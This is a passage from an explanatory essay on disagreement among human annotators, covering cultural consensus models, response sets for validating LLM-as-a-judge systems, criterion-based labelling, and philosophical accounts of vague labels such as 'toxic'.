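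For yes-or-no questions, the left side is 2M_ij − 1. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 86% of questions, Ann and Cara on 72.5%, and Ben and Cara on 70%. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, so Ann's competence is 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Cara's is 0.5. Three people with positive figures like these provide little test of the model, but adding a fourth provides a better one. If Dan's corrected agreement with Ann is 0.54, his competence must be 0.6, and his corrected agreement should be 0.48 with Ben and 0.30 with Cara. If he agrees with Cara on almost everything, a single answer key can't explain the answers.

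For larger groups, researchers put the corrected figures in a table and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying factor explains. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, the rest should be small and decrease slowly, and everyone should have a positive score on the first factor. Someone with a negative score would tend to give the opposite of the key's answers.

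Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the estimated answer key was right on 39 of the 40.

Romney and colleagues applied their cultural consensus model to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. On whether each disease is contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, so the 24 informants seemed to share one set of beliefs. On whether each disease needs "hot" or "cold" medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. The other 12 didn't share one set of answers either. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent common belief about hot and cold medicines.

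However, the eigenvalue rule can miss a minority. In the earlier example of ten annotators and 100 comments, three people always objected to a slur that appeared in 20 of the comments, and everyone agreed about the other 80. Corrected agreement is 1 within each camp and 0.6 between them. The eigenvalues are 8.4 and 1.6, a ratio of just over five, much like that of the general knowledge test, and all ten people have positive scores, so the data pass. A careful analyst would suspect a second factor only because the remaining eigenvalues are all zero. If the project had used only the 20 comments with the slur, the camps would have had scores of opposite sign and the data would have failed. The result therefore depends on how many uncontroversial comments a project includes.

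*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to comparing eigenvalues, based on the share of prediction mistakes that a model removes. A simple version of this measure would also miss the three annotators. Guessing "harmless" every time gets 460 of the 1,000 labels wrong, and using the majority's answers as the key gets 60 wrong, a reduction of 87%.

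Even a clear pass doesn't show that the shared answers are true. The one general knowledge question that the method got wrong was whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students said yes, but the star was Kirk Douglas. In Guatemala, 17 of the 24 informants said that polio isn't contagious. Polio is contagious, although their answer may be a fair record of what people in the town believed.

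Failing the test also doesn't show that there is no fact to know. If people who know no chemistry guess on a chemistry exam, no answer key will explain who agrees with whom, even though every question has a correct answer.

### Marking every acceptable answer

A different approach is to ask annotators whether they see a single correct answer in the first place. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of their paper on stable response sets, ask raters to mark every answer that could reasonably apply. A forced choice hides the difference between populations like these:

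| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Forced choice of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40%, of whom half choose "toxic" | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 100%, of whom 60% choose "toxic" | 60% |

In the first population, 60% of people would accept "toxic" as an answer, in the second 80%, and in the third everyone. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, forced choices can't recover these figures, however many are collected, unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. Adding a "maybe" option for such cases would be enough.

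The problem affects how companies choose an automated judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs in place of people. Suppose people find 60 comments clear-cut and would accept either label for another 40, but choose "not toxic" for those 40 when forced to pick one. Two judges both label the 60 clear comments correctly. On the other 40, judge A also accepts either label but chooses "toxic" when forced, while judge B accepts only "not toxic". B therefore agrees with people's forced choices on all 100 comments, and A on only 60. But if a platform wants to remove any comment that is toxic on a reasonable reading, A's response sets lead to the right decision on all 100 comments and B's on only 60.

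Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In their simulations, rater error usually had less effect than forced choice. Errors in the human ratings affect the comparison with every judge, so they often don't change the ranking. Forced choice can change it because people and models may resolve the same doubtful cases in opposite directions.

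The toxicity data contained only forced choices, so in the earlier version of the paper the researchers had to assume how many people would have accepted "toxic" without choosing it. When they assumed 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched people's decisions on 68% of comments and Mistral Small on 52%. When they assumed 30%, Claude matched on 55% and Mistral on 84%. The ranking of the judges therefore depended on an assumption that the researchers couldn't check with the existing labels.

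Response sets are the most direct evidence so far that a person sees no single right answer. Guerdan and colleagues call this "rating indeterminacy", but it describes raters' judgments and doesn't imply that no single right answer exists. A doctor looking at a blurred scan might mark two diagnoses as reasonable, although the patient has only one of the conditions. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, traces the lack of a single correct response to either missing context or a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

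### Splitting a label into criteria

Researchers can look for the source of a disagreement by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. For "toxic", they might ask whether a comment contains an insult, whether it targets a group, and whether it is sarcastic. If two annotators answer all of these alike and still disagree about "toxic", they probably have different standards for what counts as toxic. If they disagree about the sarcasm, they have understood the comment differently, and more context might help. The narrow questions would separate the two explanations of "Whatever you say, boss", at least for annotators who can say what they noticed.

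Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied how sentences in commercial documents persuade buyers. They used nine yes-or-no criteria, three for each category of persuasion (performance, user experience and safety). They checked whether annotators applied each criterion consistently, and how often criteria from different categories applied to the same sentence.

Most of the inconsistency came from a few criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, but the original task allowed only one category per sentence. When a sentence promises both lower costs and better safety, annotators may therefore agree about everything it says and still choose different labels. Allowing two labels would remove that disagreement, since it comes from the one-category limit.

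A split vote on a single criterion is harder to interpret. Rair and colleagues leave open whether it means that the wording is unclear or that people legitimately differ, and it may also result from carelessness. To avoid counting sentences where a criterion is plainly irrelevant, the method analyzes only those where at least a chosen number of annotators said yes. Suppose one yes vote is enough, and a criterion clearly applies to 20 of 1,000 sentences. If five annotators each click "yes" by mistake on 2% of the others, about 94 more sentences enter the analysis with a split vote. The criterion then looks unstable on 82% of the sentences analyzed. Requiring two yes votes would reduce the 94 to about four.

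Criteria for a label can themselves be vague. "Insult" has borderline cases, as "toxic" does, and annotators who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether "ridiculous" is an insult.

### Why labels can't refute a hidden boundary

Together, these tests can identify careless annotators, distinct groups of annotators, and annotators who waver. However, someone who believes in a hidden fact, in indeterminacy, or in relative truth can explain every result.

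| Finding | Hidden fact | Indeterminacy | Relative truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people always take the same side | One camp has a blind spot | Each camp makes a vague word precise in its own way | Each camp is right by its own standard |
| People change their answers | They can't tell where the line is | There is no line to find | Their standards are unsettled or have shifted |
| One person accepts both answers | They can't rule either out | The meaning allows both | Their own standard allows both |
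| Nearly everyone agrees | They are right, or share an error | The case is clear, or people share a habit | They share a standard |

Whatever labels people give to a comment, one can suppose that it is toxic and that their errors follow exactly the pattern needed to produce those labels, or that it is harmless and that a different pattern of errors produces the same labels. The observed labels are equally probable either way, so by Bayes' theorem they don't change the odds between the two suppositions. The same argument applies to explanations, repeated answers and response sets, because a theory of how people go wrong can cover those too.

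Evidence can show that there is no hidden fact only if we also make assumptions about how annotators err. The three annotators who object to the slur always agree with one another, which rules out independent mistakes. But someone who thinks there is a hidden fact can reply that the three share a bias, or that the other seven do.

Dawid and Skene's model assumes a hidden fact that enough independent, better-than-chance annotators would reveal, so statistical tests can count against it. Williamson's sharp boundary is a different kind of hidden fact. He holds that nobody can know where it lies, so statistical tests have no bearing on it. An epistemicist like Williamson should even distrust a model that becomes almost certain about a borderline comment after a hundred votes.

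A believer in indeterminacy can fairly object that annotation data can't support a sharp boundary, because a sharp boundary is compatible with every possible result. But the claim that there is no further fact doesn't predict any particular vote either. The better argument for indeterminacy is about meaning. If the guidelines, the context and the way people use the word all leave a comment's status open, it is hard to see what else could make "toxic" the correct label. Williamson would answer that use does fix a boundary, but he can't show how, and no labelling project could confirm or refute his argument from classical logic.

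Informed people often hold firm views about a contested comment and correct their own slips without giving up their standards. Relativism can explain both, whereas if there were no fact about the comment, they might be expected to be indifferent. But people who share a false belief behave the same way. A group convinced that polio isn't contagious could answer consistently, catch its own clerical errors and be confident throughout.

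Relativists and believers in indeterminacy also disagree about what follows when annotators split over a label: relativists think both sides are right, while believers in indeterminacy think neither is. Asking annotators whether someone who gave the other label made a mistake would be more relevant to this question than collecting more labels. Their answers would show how people use the word "toxic", although people may be no better at describing its meaning than at applying it.

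### Can an undetectable fact matter?

A practical researcher might say that none of this matters, because an undetectable fact can play no part in training. Suppose people in two worlds give identical labels to identical comments, but the boundary of "toxic" is slightly different in each world. A network starting from the same settings would go through the same calculations in both worlds and end up with the same outputs and test score. So the network can't have learned the boundary, and telling developers to aim for it gives them nothing they can act on.

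This is a strong argument about method, and it means an epistemicist has no better reason than anyone else to replace a 60/40 split among annotators with the single label "toxic".

The boundary could exist even if it made no difference to training. Suppose the original of a blurred CIFAR-10 photograph is lost and nobody remembers whether the animal was a cat or a dog. With the same pixels and labels, training would go the same way in either case, but the animal was still one or the other.

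People know what makes an animal a cat, though, and somebody could have checked at the time. Romney and colleagues could identify the *Spartacus* error because they had a source other than the students. For a borderline toxic comment, nobody can describe a comparable check, so the case for a hidden fact has to rest on a theory of language or ethics, which can't come from the labels.

The question still matters to a user who appeals after a platform removes a borderline comment. If there is a hidden boundary, the platform may have made a mistake that nobody can ever prove. If there is no fact about whether the comment is toxic, the platform made a choice that the meaning of "toxic" left open, and the user can ask for a clearer rule or a fairer procedure. If the truth is relative to a standard, the user can ask whose standard the platform applied, and why.
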